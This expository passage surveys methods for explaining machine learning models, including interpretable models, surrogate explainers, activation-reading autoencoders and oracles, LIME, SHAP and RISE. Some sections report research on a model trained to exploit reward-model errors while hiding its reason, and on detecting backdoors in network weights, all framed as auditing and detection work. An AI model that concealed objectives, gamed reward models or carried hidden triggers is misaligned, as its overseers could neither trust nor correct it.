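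Both proofs come with versions for Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from definitions and earlier steps. A mathematician who relies on it must trust the small core of Lean that applies these rules and confirm that the formal statement expresses VP ≠ VNP. She does not have to trust the model, or know anything about its parameters or why it tried one idea before another, because the proof would be equally valid if a random generator of symbols had produced it. The proof gives reasons why the theorem is true but does not explain the model that wrote it.

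People can rely on a system they do not understand if they can verify its output. This works for mathematical proofs because mathematics has an exact standard of correctness and checking a finished proof is far easier than finding one. Few decisions about people have either advantage. When a bank refuses a loan, no document can prove that the applicant would have failed to repay it, and the bank will never find out because she never receives the money. Checking one output also would not show whether the next is correct. For credit, the bank can verify only properties of the model, such as the rule that extra income never hurts an application, and those do not settle whether a particular refusal was justified.

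### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the usual remedy and recommends models that people can read in the first place. Her argument rests on a distinction that Boris Babic and colleagues describe in a passage quoted by HealthExec. An interpretable system makes its decisions with a transparent function, while an explained system makes them with an opaque function and uses a surrogate to explain them.

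Rudin argues that the second arrangement is either misleading or unnecessary. If the surrogate differs from the opaque model anywhere, it gives a false account of some decisions. If it never differs, the owner could use it directly and discard the opaque model. For example, a bank that knows the 1.4 rule has no reason to keep using the six-parameter network or to explain it to applicants.

Rudin argues that simple models are not usually much less accurate than complex ones, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as age, income or a blood test result. She reasons that many different models often fit such data about equally well, and that a large, varied set of good models is likely to include a simple one, although finding it may take a lot of computation.

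Her main example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and may draw on more than 130 items of information. Rudin and her collaborators found a rule that uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. Both were right in only about two cases out of three, so their similar accuracy may partly reflect how hard reoffending is to predict by any method. Still, the rule has a clear advantage in court, because anyone can see that it treats young men more harshly than young women and can argue that it should not.

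Cinà and colleagues describe a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as readable as the scoring sheets doctors already use. They accept that some simple models perform worse, and would decide case by case whether the loss is worth it. Rudin proposes a stricter rule for high-stakes decisions, under which nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Under a milder version, anyone who sells an opaque model would have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, which would at least replace a general dispute about accuracy with a measurement for each task.

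### What the pneumonia model shows

Both sides cite a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. It ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule under which asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

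The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have removed the care that made their risk low. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern and might contain others that nobody could see, so the researchers chose logistic regression instead, even though it was less accurate.

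By 2015, Caruana and colleagues no longer had to give up so much accuracy. They fitted a model that adds up one curve for each feature and a limited number of terms for pairs of features:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

A doctor can see how much the curve for age or the term for asthma adds to the risk, and correct a term that would be dangerous in use. This model scored 0.86, slightly better than the 0.85 scored by a random forest, an opaque combination of many decision trees.

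London reads the case differently. The prediction was accurate for patients who receive standard care, and it would be useful for finding those who remain at high risk despite that care. In his view, the mistake was using it to decide who needs care in the first place. The lesson would then be to approve a model only for the decision for which it has been validated. Readable models might even add to the danger, because people tend to mistake a readable association for a cause.

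London is right about the mistake, but the case also shows that such mistakes can be hard to notice. Accuracy on held-back patients would not have revealed it, because those with asthma had also received intensive care. A trial that followed the model's advice could have revealed it, but only after patients had been harmed. The researchers found it without a trial because one of their models was readable and they knew enough medicine to distrust the rule. This is good evidence that somebody should be able to inspect a model before it goes to trial. It does not show that the deployed model must be readable, because the researchers used a readable model to learn of a possible problem in an opaque one.

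### Where no simple model can do the task

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies to data whose features are already meaningful. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a model that recognises objects must first build useful features out of thousands of pixels. Delseny and colleagues list ease of interpretation as a strength of linear models and poor performance on complex or high-dimensional problems as a weakness. Some image classifiers compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, so a person can see which examples determined the answer. They still use a deep network to measure similarity, just as the husky classifier used one for its features.

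Simple models are even harder to build for language. A list of word scores can sort messages by topic, but no model simple enough for a person to follow line by line can summarise a contract or answer an unexpected question. In its work on sparse circuits, OpenAI tried to narrow this gap by training language models in which most weights are zero. Its researchers could trace how these models perform simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. They estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so for now researchers can use them to study language models but not to replace ordinary ones.

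Rudin's advice can still apply to part of a task. Suppose an applicant sends the bank a letter about her finances. A language model could extract her income and debt, and the bank could then apply the rule about 1.4 times the debt. The language model remains opaque, but the applicant can compare the two numbers with her letter and dispute either one. This works when the decision depends on only a few facts. If the bank instead asks the model whether the letter as a whole makes her seem reliable, there is no short list of facts to check or simple rule to apply. The bank can then test the model, try to explain it, or decide not to ask the question.

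## Explaining with a separate model

A bank can leave its credit model unchanged and use a second model, called a third-party explainer, to describe it. The explainer can answer in words, which a refused applicant can follow more easily than a heat map or a list of gradients. The credit model also keeps its accuracy, because the bank doesn't have to simplify or retrain it. But the explainer is a trained model too, so its explanations depend on its training data.

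### Learning from people's sentences

Thakur and Fischmeister were thinking of explainers for images. In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues built one for a network that identifies 200 species of North American birds. They wanted it to produce sentences that are true of the photograph and distinguish the species from others. For example, a western grebe has a white neck and a black back, but so does a Laysan albatross. The grebe's red eye distinguishes it from the albatross.

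The explainer writes one word at a time. Its inputs are the predicted species and a list of activations from just before the classifier's output, so it needs internal access. Training combines two losses. The relevance loss is high when the explainer gives a low probability to the next word of a sentence that a person wrote about the photograph. The discriminative loss applies to sentences that the explainer generates. A separate classifier reads such a sentence without seeing the photograph and estimates the probability of the correct species, which becomes the reward. Training minimises

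loss = relevance loss − λ × average reward

where λ sets how much the reward counts. Gradients cannot pass through the choice of a word, because a word is either chosen or not. The training procedure therefore samples whole sentences and makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward.

Neither loss depends on how the bird classifier reached its answer. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which describes how a network arrives at an output, from justification, which points to visible evidence for that output. They chose justification because it may be more useful to non-experts.

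Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five systems for 91 photographs. The full explainer did best, with an average rank of 2.78, but a system given only the species name came close, with 2.92. Hendricks and colleagues also gave the explainer a photograph of a cliff swallow wrongly labelled as a painted bunting, a colourful species, and the resulting sentence included colours that were not in the picture. The explainer produces a justification for whatever label it receives, drawing partly on what birds with that label usually look like.

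A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), added a critic, another model that checks whether phrases such as "red eye" fit the image. The critic can catch invented colours, but not phrases that accurately describe something in the image that the classifier ignored.

In *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), Park and colleagues trained a system that answers questions about images or names the activity they show, writes a sentence of justification, and highlights the supporting region. People judging whether its answers were correct were right 57.5% of the time without explanations and 70.0% with them. For activities, the figures were 51.5%, about chance, and 80.5%. The explanations clearly helped, but they could have done so without being faithful to what the system relied on, because a person can compare the claimed evidence with the picture and notice that it does not support the answer.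 An earlier version of the work, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), reports that the model need not attend to the same evidence when it makes a decision and when it justifies that decision.

Thakur and Fischmeister object to both systems because of the cost of collecting explanations from people. Park and colleagues had to crowdsource two new datasets, but Hendricks and colleagues reused nearly 59,000 bird descriptions that other researchers had collected. Those descriptions do not explain why a bird belongs to its species. A larger problem than cost is that sentences written by people contain no information about the classifier, so a million more would only make the explainer better at writing what people write.

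### A decision tree fitted to a network's answers

An explainer that learns from the base model's answers instead is called a surrogate. A global surrogate covers all inputs, unlike the local ones that LIME fits. Trepan, an early method presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), turns a network into a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions.

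Trepan submits a sample of inputs to the network, looks for the question that best separates the network's outputs, and then does the same within each branch. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data because every split leaves fewer examples in each branch, but Trepan can generate new inputs that satisfy a branch's conditions and have the network classify them. Craven (1996) later described the approach as ordinary learning from examples, where the thing to be learned is the network. Trepan needs only query access to the network and no human explanations.

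Researchers measure a surrogate's fidelity as the share of inputs on which it agrees with the base model. The loan model approves applicants whose income exceeds 1.4 times their debt. Suppose incomes and debts are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000 dollars, and each question in the tree can involve only income or only debt. The best tree with a single question approves anyone who owes less than about 36,000 dollars, and it agrees with the model on 82% of applicants. Adding questions makes the tree more faithful but harder to read. It never matches the model exactly, because it can only approximate the sloping boundary with a staircase of smaller and smaller steps.

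A tree that predicts as accurately as a network does not necessarily describe that network. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* applied Trepan to a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and the resulting tree predicted the rate as well as the network did. But two models that each predict the direction of a currency correctly 60% of the time can still disagree on as many as 80% of days. Equal accuracy does support Rudin's advice to use the readable model instead.

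Readable trees share the limits of other simple models, and nobody has a short list of questions that would predict a language model's replies.

### From activations to text and back

Language models can write fluent explanations in place of people, but it is harder to reward a good explanation when nobody knows the correct one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) propose judging an explanation by whether another model can use it to rebuild the activations it describes. They developed the method at the AI company Anthropic and published it in May 2026.

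A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, a given layer of the base model holds a long list of activations, *h*, which the researchers scale to a standard length. They then use two modified copies of the base model:

- The verbaliser receives *h* in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation *z* of a few short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor reads only *z* and outputs an estimate *ĥ* of the original activations.

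The base model itself stays frozen. Training tries to make the reconstruction loss small:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The loss, L, is the squared distance between the original list and the rebuilt one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where V is the loss from always guessing the average activation. A fraction of 0.7 thus means that L is 30% of V.

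An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never seen activations in place of a word, so the researchers use a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise the features of each passage that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

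In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activations, and training makes those with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. A penalty limits how far it drifts from its initial style. The reconstructor also learns from the new explanations during this stage. By the end, the systems explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

The loss does not require *z* to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers reworded explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

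A further experiment tested whether the explanations describe something that affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ends in "had to grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of its activations at the end of the first line already referred to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the base model's activations at that point. The new line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This result is much better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible sentence about a bird, although it concerns only one rhyme and the intervention often failed.

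The method has also led researchers to a fault in training data that people could confirm independently. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began, often before anything in the question hinted at that language. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

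Such explanations require a lot of computing instead of human writing. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser then writes around 500 tokens to explain the activations at a single token, so running it on every token a model processes is impractical.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help an auditor find something a model conceals. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study. According to the documents, reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 unusual preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide the reason.

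The auditor was a language model that could talk to the altered Haiku and use various tools. To succeed, it had to report that Haiku knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models, not just list Haiku's odd habits. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, auditors with the new explanations succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without the explanations succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading Haiku's internals.

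This is a gain on a hard task, but about six in seven audits still failed. The explanations helped auditors connect the odd habits to their common cause, but did not help them find more of those habits. When auditors could search the early training data, which contained the invented study, the search worked well on its own and the explanations added nothing.

The choice of layer probably helped. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found signs of the hidden objective. When they read from two-thirds of the way through, the explanations mentioned particular habits but not reward models. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

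### Answering questions about activations and weights

A natural language autoencoder gives a general description, which may leave out what an auditor wants to know. An activation oracle instead takes activations and a question, such as whether the user is angry. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models on about a million examples whose answers they could work out from the text that produced the activations. The questions covered a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications of a passage, and the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only ten hours on one high-end processor.

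The oracle was tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one game, the base model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads the model's internals. On a task with instructions hidden in code, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The oracle's training included no activations from a model with a secret, so it had learned something more general than how to answer its training questions.

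The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles and found that rewording a question could shift a test score by ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a model's reply on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but irrelevant theory about memorable brand names. An explainer that gives a description without being asked a question has less material for inventing such a theory.

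Both methods require running the base model on an input first, so they may miss a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to remove this limitation by having a language model read the weights directly. A small added layer converts each row of weights into something the language model can process like a word. The language model then answers questions about the network, such as whether any of its neurons are dead.

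Kabra and colleagues trained this oracle on around 4,400 small networks with various harmless defects and no backdoors. They then tested it on 50 networks with backdoors and 50 without. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen network with a backdoor a higher suspicion score than one without. The AUROC was 0.93 when the trigger was always the first token, and 0.81 across four kinds of attack, some of which they had designed to leave faint traces. Simple statistics of the weights matched the oracle on the attack they suited best but did no better than chance on others, while the oracle's AUROC never fell below 0.74.

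These networks had only about 2,000 parameters, and the oracle's error rates would also be a problem in practice. At the setting that caught 94% of the simplest backdoors, it wrongly flagged 20% of clean networks. If 100 out of 10,000 networks had such backdoors, it would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 1,980, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. The oracle also cannot describe how a backdoor works, because it picks up only statistical traces of one.

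### Whose knowledge the explainer reports

An explainer that takes the loan model's activations as input might output that the applicant's debt was too high for her income. This explanation may be based on the activations, or it may only describe what is usually true of refused loans, much as the bird explainer added colours that suited the label.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this possibility on trained verbalisers of the question-answering type. Earlier work had evaluated these verbalisers by, for example, giving them activations from a text that names a country and asking which currency the country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the language model that saw the text but no activations. With Llama 3, the verbaliser and the ordinary copy were each right 64%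 of the time. With Ministral, the ordinary copy was right 68% of the time and the verbaliser 61%. The verbaliser may still have used the activations, but its accuracy on these questions cannot show that they were useful, because a model can do as well without them.

Li and colleagues then designed a test that depends on them. They trained the base model on biographies of invented people and asked the verbaliser, which had not seen the biographies, about those people's countries and tastes. When the facts followed common associations with each name, the verbaliser gave the right country 72% of the time. When the facts were shuffled among the people, that fell to 3%, and the verbaliser's answers fitted the unshuffled facts better than the ones the base model had learned. When the countries and foods were also invented, it got nothing right.

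In the reverse test, only the verbaliser had learned about the invented people, so it should have found nothing about them in the base model's activations. It still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the topic. An auditor might have concluded that the base model knew these facts.

The scores may have been poor partly because the facts were hard for any method to extract from the activations. In a related test, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations was right only about 25% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of this work, built their own set of invented people. Their oracles were right about 14% of the time on openly available models, where an untrained explainer was right 5% of the time, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. These results and those for the secret words, which never appeared in the text, show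 that explainers can extract some information from activations that the input does not contain. But a correct answer is weak evidence that they did so in a particular case.

The audit of the altered Haiku is harder to interpret because its verbaliser began as a copy of that model and so already contained traces of the invented study. The verbaliser's references to reward models may have come from the activations or from its own weights. This makes little difference to the auditor, because the copy's knowledge came from the model under investigation. It matters more if someone uses the result as evidence that the method reads activations accurately.

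### Invented details

Explanations of activations also contain plain errors. When a passage concerns a Korean dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king whom the passage never mentions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often such confabulation occurs by using a language model to split explanations into separate claims and compare each with the source text. For each of the four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims.

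The figure probably overstates the errors about the base model, because a claim that the model is about to write "rabbit", for example, may be true even though the text so far does not support it. Still, many of the claims were wrong. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names instead.

The same explanations contained a lot of useful information. A reader model that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Explanations can be both false and informative because reconstruction training rewards any text that helps rebuild the activations. For example, a wrong name can still convey that the passage is about somebody's name. When researchers used deliberately false summaries for the warm start, the resulting autoencoder explained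 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although less than 1% of its claims were true of the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that confabulation stayed roughly constant during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss, which rewards an explanation only for improving the single best guess at the activations. Suppose the activations could point up, down, left or right, and an explanation correctly narrows these to left or right. The best guess is the average of the possible directions, which is zero both before and after, so the explanation gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards explanations for ruling out possibilities. On Google's Gemma-3-12B, it reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78% to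 61% with little change in usefulness.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge the problem and advise people to read explanations for their themes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about its general theme but only 24% of claims about specific details. Claims that recur in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. The researchers treat what the explanations suggest as a hypothesis and check it by other means, as they did with the Russian replies. Their evidence for these rules comes from claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody has shown that the rules work as well for claims about a model's reasoning.

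Asking the same question repeatedly also helps with activation oracles. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles, which were right between 17% and 65% of the time on the secret-word game. Asking an oracle to rate its own confidence was useless. In two answers about the secret word "blue", one correct and one wrong, it gave its confidence as 100% both times. When the researchers asked each question twenty times, the correct answer came up in 75% of the replies in the first case, while the most common answer in the second case came up in only 10%. Low agreement can expose a random guess. Checking for agreement is less useful against an explainer that fills gaps from its own knowledge, because a stereotype about a name can produce the same wrong answer every time.

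## Explaining by changing the input

Input perturbation tests the base model directly, whereas a third-party explainer produces a description that somebody must then check against the model. If deleting one sentence from a loan application turns a refusal into an approval, the refusal depended on that sentence. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compare this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for causes by comparing cases that differ in one circumstance. They show that 26 explanation methods work this way and differ only in how they remove part of the input, which output they study and how they turn the results into scores.

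Perturbation works on any kind of model because it needs only query access. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, note that this lets people compare different models using the same procedure. A regulator who doubts a vendor's explanation can repeat the experiment without the vendor's help. The main drawbacks are time, because every change requires another run of the model, and some inconsistency, because the results can depend on which changes the method happens to try.

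### Removing one part at a time

Consider a model with three features:

f = 2a + b + 4ac

Each feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if somebody has removed it. The last term is an interaction, which adds 4 only when a and c are both present. The input to explain has all three features, so the output is 7. A person with query access cannot see the formula but can collect these outputs:

| Features kept | Output |
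|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a | 2 |
| b | 1 |
| c | 0 |
| a and b | 3 |
| a and c | 6 |
| b and c | 1 |
| a, b and c | 7 |

The simplest explanation removes one feature at a time from the full input. Removing a lowers the output from 7 to 1, a drop of 6. Removing b lowers it to 6, a drop of 1, and removing c lowers it to 3, a drop of 4. Each drop accurately describes the model, but the drops add up to 11, more than the full output of 7. Removing either a or c also removes the 4 points contributed by their interaction, so those points are counted twice.

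Removing one feature at a time can also give features too little credit. If a model's output is the larger of a and b, and both are 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Both features then score zero, even though they alone determine the output.

For images, this method is called occlusion. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". The classifier was therefore using the dog and not just its surroundings.

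The resulting map depends on the size of the square. A small square may leave enough of an object visible for the classifier to recognise it, while a large one cannot show which part mattered. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settles on 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness, a judgement about how the map looks.

### Fitting a simple model around one input

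LIME, the method that exposed the husky classifier's reliance on snow, removes several parts at once and fits a surrogate to the results. As *Why Should I Trust You?* explains, it first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, and runs the base model on each copy. Finally, it looks for the linear surrogate g that minimises

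Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is a changed input, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the original input z keeps. The squared term measures how far the surrogate's output is from the base model's. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the original input grows, so the surrogate has to be most accurate for small changes. The setting σ controls how quickly the weight shrinks.

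The term Ω(g) keeps the explanation short by ruling out any surrogate that uses more than K parts. Trying every set of K parts would take too long, so LIME chooses them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes small scores to zero. It then fits the scores of the chosen parts by weighted least squares.

Suppose LIME uses all eight inputs in the table and may keep all three features. If every input has the same weight, the best fit is

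g = −1 + 4a + b + 2c

If D² is the number of features removed and σ is 1, the scores become about 4.9, 1 and 2.9. As σ approaches zero, they approach 6, 1 and 4, the drops from removing one feature at a time. Changing σ can therefore double the score for c even though the model stays the same. With a large σ, a score measures a feature's average effect over many partial inputs, and with a small σ, it measures the feature's effect when almost everything else is present. The loan applicant probably cares more about the effect measured with a small σ, but anyone reading a LIME explanation needs to know which σ produced it to interpret it properly.

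LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the parts it divides the input into. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No choice of image patches would reveal that the classifier relies on the sepia tone. LIME's linear surrogate may also fit the model badly, even close to the input, but LIME can measure that error on its own samples and report it. In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image classifier.

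### Sharing out the output

The scores 6, 1 and 4 add up to 11, not 7, so they are not shares of the output. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is game theory's standard way to divide a total among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features. A feature's Shapley value is the increase in the output it causes when features are added one at a time to the empty input, averaged over every possible order.

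| Order of adding | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| b, a, c | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| b, c, a | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Whichever of a and c comes second receives the 4 points from the interaction. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 2 of those points. The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 7. For a set F of features, the general formula is

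φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this idea to machine learning under the name SHAP. They consider explanations that give each feature one score and add the scores up, and they require three properties. The scores plus a starting value for the empty input must equal the output being explained. A missing feature must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's score must not fall. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three.

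This is a strong argument for Shapley values if people need one score per feature. But the scores don't show the interaction. A model with the formula 4a + b + 2c would get the same scores, even though c adds 2 by itself in that model and adds nothing without a in the original. Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit in two simple cases, and the most common answers were closer to SHAP's than to LIME's. That suggests people find the division fair, but not that it describes the function.

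An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of features. Three features have 8 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Kernel SHAP reduces the cost by sampling combinations and fitting a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but with different weights. A combination that keeps k of M features has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features. With three features, this is 1/3 for each of the six partial inputs. It is infinite for the empty and full inputs, so the surrogate must match them exactly. The fit is then 0 + 4a + b + 2c. LIME with equal weights found the same three scores, but its constant of −1 gave the full input an output of 6 instead of 7.

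### What takes the place of a missing feature

So far, removing a feature has meant setting it to zero. A real loan application has no obvious equivalent, because the credit model needs some income and some debt to calculate a score. The values that replace missing features are called the baseline, and choosing a different baseline can reverse an explanation.

The refused applicant earned 40,000 dollars, owed 30,000 and scored −0.5. Against a baseline of no income and no debt, which scores 0, the Shapley values are 5.75 for income and −6.25 for debt, so her income helped her and her debt is the reason for the refusal. Against the average applicant, who earns 80,000 dollars, owes 20,000 and scores 9, the values are −7 for income and −2.5 for debt, so her income is the main reason. Either set of values would be almost meaningless in a refusal letter that didn't state the baseline.

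A single baseline is also arbitrary, so many methods average the output over a range of replacement values. SHAP's definition uses values that are likely given the remaining features. These are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee's practical methods usually assume that the features are independent. Such a method might combine the applicant's debt with a random person's income, and so test the model on an applicant who is very unlikely to exist.

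Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, object that a model's accuracy on realistic data doesn't show how it behaves on improbable or impossible inputs. They add that explanations can change greatly with the choice of perturbations, and that adversaries have exploited the difference between realistic and unrealistic inputs to fool LIME and SHAP. For example, a vendor could build a model that behaves fairly on artificial inputs but unfairly on real ones.

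Covert and colleagues recommend drawing replacements from the values that are likely given the remaining features, which they argue is the only approach consistent with the rules of probability. This produces more realistic inputs, but it changes what the scores mean. Suppose postcodes predict incomes and the credit model uses only income. When both are missing, restoring the postcode changes the likely incomes and therefore the average output, so the postcode gets a score even though the model never uses it. This score may interest a regulator looking for indirect discrimination, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know what the model computes.

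### Random masks

The method that Thakur and Fischmeister set out to improve is called RISE. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average output over random masks that keep it. In their notation, I is the image, Mᵢ is one of N masks, and λ is a pixel:

S(λ) ≈ [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

The symbol ⊙ means that the mask multiplies the image pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value.

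RISE makes each mask from a grid of 7 by 7 cells. It keeps each cell with a probability of one half, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. Switching single pixels on and off would produce sharp visual noise that could itself confuse the classifier. Even the 7 by 7 grid has 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, or about 560 trillion, so Petsiuk and colleagues sampled 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50.

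In the example with three features, the average output is 4.5 when a mask keeps a, 3 when it keeps b and 3.5 when it keeps c. All three scores include the overall average of 2.5, so the score for b looks high for a feature that only ever adds 1. Subtracting 2.5 leaves 2, 0.5 and 1, which are half the Shapley values. Including the average doesn't affect comparisons between regions in a heat map, but the raw scores are not shares of the output.

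RISE can show why a classifier gives an odd answer. ResNet50 predicted a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. The maps can be noisy, particularly when objects differ in size, because a few thousand masks give only an estimate of the average. As with any random sample, halving the noise takes about four times as many masks.

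### Scoring a map by deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores for comparing maps without asking people which one looks right. For the deletion score, pixels are removed starting with the most important, and the probability of the predicted class is plotted against the fraction removed. The probability should fall quickly if the map is good, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For the insertion score, pixels are restored to a blurred image in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

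On ImageNet with ResNet50, RISE had an insertion score of 0.727, against 0.694 for LIME and 0.662 for a sliding square. RISE also had the best deletion score of the methods tested. However, RISE used 8,000 samples and LIME only 1,000, so part of the advantage may have come from the extra queries.

Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. For f = 2a + b + 4ac, every method so far ranks a first, c second and b third, so they all get the same scores even though they assign different numbers. Deleting in that order gives outputs of 7, 1, 1 and 0, and an area of 1.83 if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. Swapping b and c gives 7, 1, 0 and 0, and a better area of 1.5, because c contributes nothing once a is deleted. The original order has the better insertion score, 3.83 against 2.83. The two scores can therefore rank the same explanations differently, even for a function this small.

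The choice of baseline also affects the insertion and deletion scores. If the first pixels restored to a plain grey canvas form an oval, a classifier may label the image a balloon with high confidence. Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred canvas for insertion to reduce such errors. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. The scores may also favour RISE over methods that work differently, because they test maps by hiding and showing pixels, which is how RISE makes its maps.

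### Thakur and Fischmeister's search for a mask

RISE draws all its masks independently. Thakur and Fischmeister instead adjust a single mask in response to the classifier's answers, hoping to need fewer queries. They start with a small random grid of cells that are on or off, and then repeat these steps:

1. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, mask the image with it, and record the probability p of the target class.
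2. Keep a random share p of the cells that are on, and switch on a random share 1 − p of the cells that are off.
3. Multiply the values of the cells that are now on by p, and set the others to zero.
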